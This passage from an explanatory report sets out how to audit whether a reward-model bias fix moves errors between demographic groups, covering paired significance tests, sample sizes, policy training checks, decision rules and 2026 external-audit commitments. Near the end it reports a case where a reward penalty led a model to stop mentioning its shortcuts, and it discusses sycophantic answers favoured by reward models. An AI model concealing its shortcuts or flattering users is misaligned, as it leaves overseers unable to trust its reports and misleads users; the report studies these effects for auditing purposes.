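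Counting changes by group reveals errors that a fix has moved from one group to another. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 pairs each. After the fix, 40 pairs in group A go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, and in group B the counts are reversed. Overall accuracy doesn't change, but accuracy falls 2 points in group A and rises 2 points in group B. The 95% interval for the 4-point difference between those changes is about 1.9 to 6.1 points.

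A significant result still doesn't prove that the fix caused the change. McNemar's test accounts for chance in which pairs were selected, but not for randomness in training. Two copies of a reward model trained without the fix might also differ on 60 pairs. The developer should train several copies with the fix and several without, and the auditor should check whether the difference between the two sets is larger than the variation within each.

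### How many pairs an audit needs

To compare accuracy between two groups with separate sets of pairs, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. z₁ depends on the significance level, and z₂ depends on the chance of detecting a real difference. At the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so distinguishing 80% accuracy from 75% takes about 1,090 pairs per group.

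Testing 20 groups requires a stricter significance level for each test. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by 20, which raises z₁ to 3.02 and the requirement to nearly 2,080 pairs per group, or about 41,500 in total. Mire and colleagues used the Holm correction, which controls the same risk of a false alarm but applies the strictest level only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the larger ones.

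Comparing two reward models on the same pairs requires fewer pairs than testing each on a separate sample. If the fix changes 10% of a group's pairs from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy for that group falls by 5 points. About 470 pairs are enough to detect that drop, before any correction for testing multiple groups.

Labeling mistakes increase the number of pairs needed. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, accuracies of 80% and 75% appear as 74% and 70%, and detecting the smaller gap takes about 1,970 pairs per group instead of 1,090. If the mistakes affect only one group's labels, they also create a false gap, because a reward model with 80% accuracy on both groups will appear to have 80% accuracy on one and 74% on the other.

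Showing that a fix did no harm usually takes more data than finding a large harm. If 30 of 1,000 pairs go from right to wrong after the fix and 30 go from wrong to right, the estimated change in accuracy is zero, but the 95% interval extends 1.5 percentage points either way. An auditor who had set a limit of one point could not conclude that the fix met it. If pairs changed at the same rate, narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 2,300 pairs.

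Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant bias in rankings, but that result alone did not rule out a penalty as large as one an earlier study had reported. They collected 12,000 more ranking positions for job applications and could then rule out a penalty of that size. They could not rule it out for loans or medical care, and they reported that it remained possible there.

### Testing the trained policies

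Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-N or a short training run, using at least two starting policies from different model families. One policy is not enough because, by their theorem, the same fix can succeed with one starting policy and move the bias with another.

According to the analysis by Shang and colleagues, training makes an answer more common when it scores above the policy's current average, and errors on answers the policy almost never writes have little effect. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a poor answer 1 point and a good one 0.5. If the policy's average is 2, training will tend to make both answers rarer. If the average is 0, both will become more common, and training will favor the poor one more strongly. A ranking error on a dialect answer could therefore be almost harmless with one policy and serious with another.

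Best-of-N takes less compute than training because the auditor can generate 16 answers to each prompt once and use both reward models to select from them. But it can only select answers that the starting policy already produces, so it may miss behaviour that appears only after training. Testing the reward models' accuracy on the starting policy's own answers doesn't replace training either. When Wen and colleagues replaced a benchmark's answers with ones from the policy they were about to optimise, accuracy did not become a consistently better predictor of the results.

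The auditor should then measure, for each group, how often the policy refuses harmless requests, complies with dangerous ones or gives wrong answers, and whether it answers in the user's dialect. *Bias at the End of the Score* shows why this matters for image models. Optimising images against reward models that their developers meant to measure quality disproportionately sexualised female subjects and reduced demographic diversity.

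Length, stated confidence and sycophancy belong in the test even when the fix concerns a group, because these features can be related to one another. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophancy, although this correlation doesn't show that it would.

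They also recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after the fix. Suppose flattering answers scored 1 point higher than other answers before the fix, and the fix halves every score difference. Training with β = 1 would then raise flattering answers from 50% of the total to 62%, instead of 73%. The fix would seem to have reduced flattery, but it would only have weakened training as a whole. Rescaling the two sets of scores to the same spread before training makes the comparison fairer.

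### Setting the decision rule beforehand

No single measure in the audit is enough to decide whether to use a fix, as three invented fixes show. The percentages are error rates, and the first column gives each group's share of prompts.

| Group | No fix | Fix 1 | Fix 2 | Fix 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard English (80%) | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Dialect (15%) | 26% | 23% | 21% | 21% |
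| Second-language English (5%) | 20% | 23% | 25% | 20% |
| All prompts | 20.9% | 23.0% | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| Worst group | 26% | 23% | 25% | 21% |
| Largest rise in any group | – | 3 points | 5 points | 0 points |

Fix 1 gives all three groups the same error rate, so it would rank first if fixes were judged only by the gaps between groups. But it closes those gaps mostly by raising error rates for the groups that had lower ones, and total error rises. Fix 2 lowers both total error and the worst group's error rate, but it moves errors to people writing in a second language, which is visible only in the last row. Only Fix 3 reduces errors without raising them for another group.

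A reasonable rule would accept a fix only if total error falls, the worst group's error rate doesn't rise, and the data rule out a rise above a stated limit in any group. The developer has to choose that limit before seeing the results to avoid the temptation to set it just above the largest rise. The rule should apply to the policies' answers as well as to the pairs.

A strict limit can also block a good fix. A one-point limit on any group's increase in error would reject a change that cuts one group's error by 10 points but raises another's by 1.5. Some developers would accept that tradeoff, and the rule can allow it if they set the terms in advance and include the group whose error rose in the published results.

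### Cost, missing groups and biased judges

The full procedure requires a lot of labelling and training. Testing 20 groups could take 41,500 labelled pairs if the auditor compares groups using separate sets. The policy test takes 16 training runs, four for each combination of two reward models and two starting policies. Developers can reduce this work by reusing the pairs for later fixes and training policies only when a fix has passed the pair and best-of-N tests. They would still have to repeat the audit when the policy's base model changes. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found its largest bias in its most accurate model, and likewise advises a new audit after every change of model design.

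Errors can also move to groups that nobody listed. Auditors can search for badly served subgroups, as multicalibration does for scores, but they will find only groups that the recorded data can describe. The same limit applies to text features, so auditors should report which groups and features they checked.

Demographic data are often missing even for listed groups. In one of the datasets in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, 71% of students had no label for socioeconomic status. If the students with labels differ from the rest, the measured gap may be too large or too small. Song and colleagues note a similar lack of public chatbot prompts with demographic information. Rewritten pairs partly avoid the problem because the auditor knows which version is in dialect without knowing anything about the user. However, they don't help with attributes that don't show in the text.

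The judge may also share the reward model's bias. Many experiments use a language model or another reward model to decide which policy is better, because human judgements are slow and costly. If both the reward model and the judge undervalue African American Language, a policy that abandons the dialect will appear to have improved. Auditors can catch this by having group members judge a sample of the answers and comparing the automatic judge's decisions with theirs, separately for each group. Agreement averaged over all groups could be high even if the judge were unreliable for one of them.

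People from the same group may disagree too, as Chance and colleagues found for reclaimed slurs. When they do, the auditor can calculate the results separately under each annotator's labels. If the fix reduces errors under some annotators' labels and increases them under others', the annotators disagree about what the model should do, and collecting more pairs won't settle it.

### What outsiders can test

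Much of this work requires only scores. Song and colleagues tested Nemotron-4-340B through a hosted service. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) audited twelve models that make structured decisions about people, including one available only as a hosted service. Outsiders can learn different things about a fix depending on the type of access they have.

| Access | Possible tests | Main limits |
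| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of the old and new reward models | Matched pairs, best-of-N, training a policy | Can't separate the fix from other changes without a copy retrained without it |
| Scores from both reward models | Matched pairs, best-of-N on the outsider's own answers | Can't examine the model's internals, and training a policy takes a very large number of queries |
| The old and new chatbots only | Differences in the answers that groups receive | Can't tell whether the reward model caused them |

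An outsider who can test both the old and new versions of a chatbot can show whether users are worse off, which may be what matters most to them. The comparison can't show that a particular fix is responsible, because the new version may also have different training data, instructions and filters. An outsider who can test only the new version can't tell whether errors moved, which is also a problem for most audits of moderation services.

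Models trained with DPO have only an implicit reward, which an outsider can't calculate from the chatbot's replies alone.

### Disclosure and required audits

Developers could publish much of the evidence that outsiders cannot produce. Google disclosed how one change to a reward went wrong in its 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, which gives figures for a penalty that led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. A comparable account of a bias fix would give, for each group, the number of pairs that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, the same counts for a copy retrained without the fix, and the results from the trained policies. A benchmark score or a general statement that the developer tested for bias would not let anyone check whether errors moved between groups.

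Outside auditors might get access that researchers lack. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) reached a voluntary agreement in September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

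The commitments Stan lists refer to model safety and safety controls but don't mention reward models or differences between groups. An auditor could treat a reward model as part of those controls, but the list doesn't require it. Whether auditors do so will probably depend on the standards each company adopts and what it hires them to examine. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a "giant loophole" in the agreement and asks who audits the auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, as the head of a company that sells AI assurance services.

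Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual safety audit would detect errors that a fix had moved to other groups only if it covered outcomes by group and the auditor could compare versions of the reward model. A developer may change the reward model several times between audits, so for this comparison it would have to keep each earlier reward model, the copies trained without the fix, the starting policies and the test pairs.
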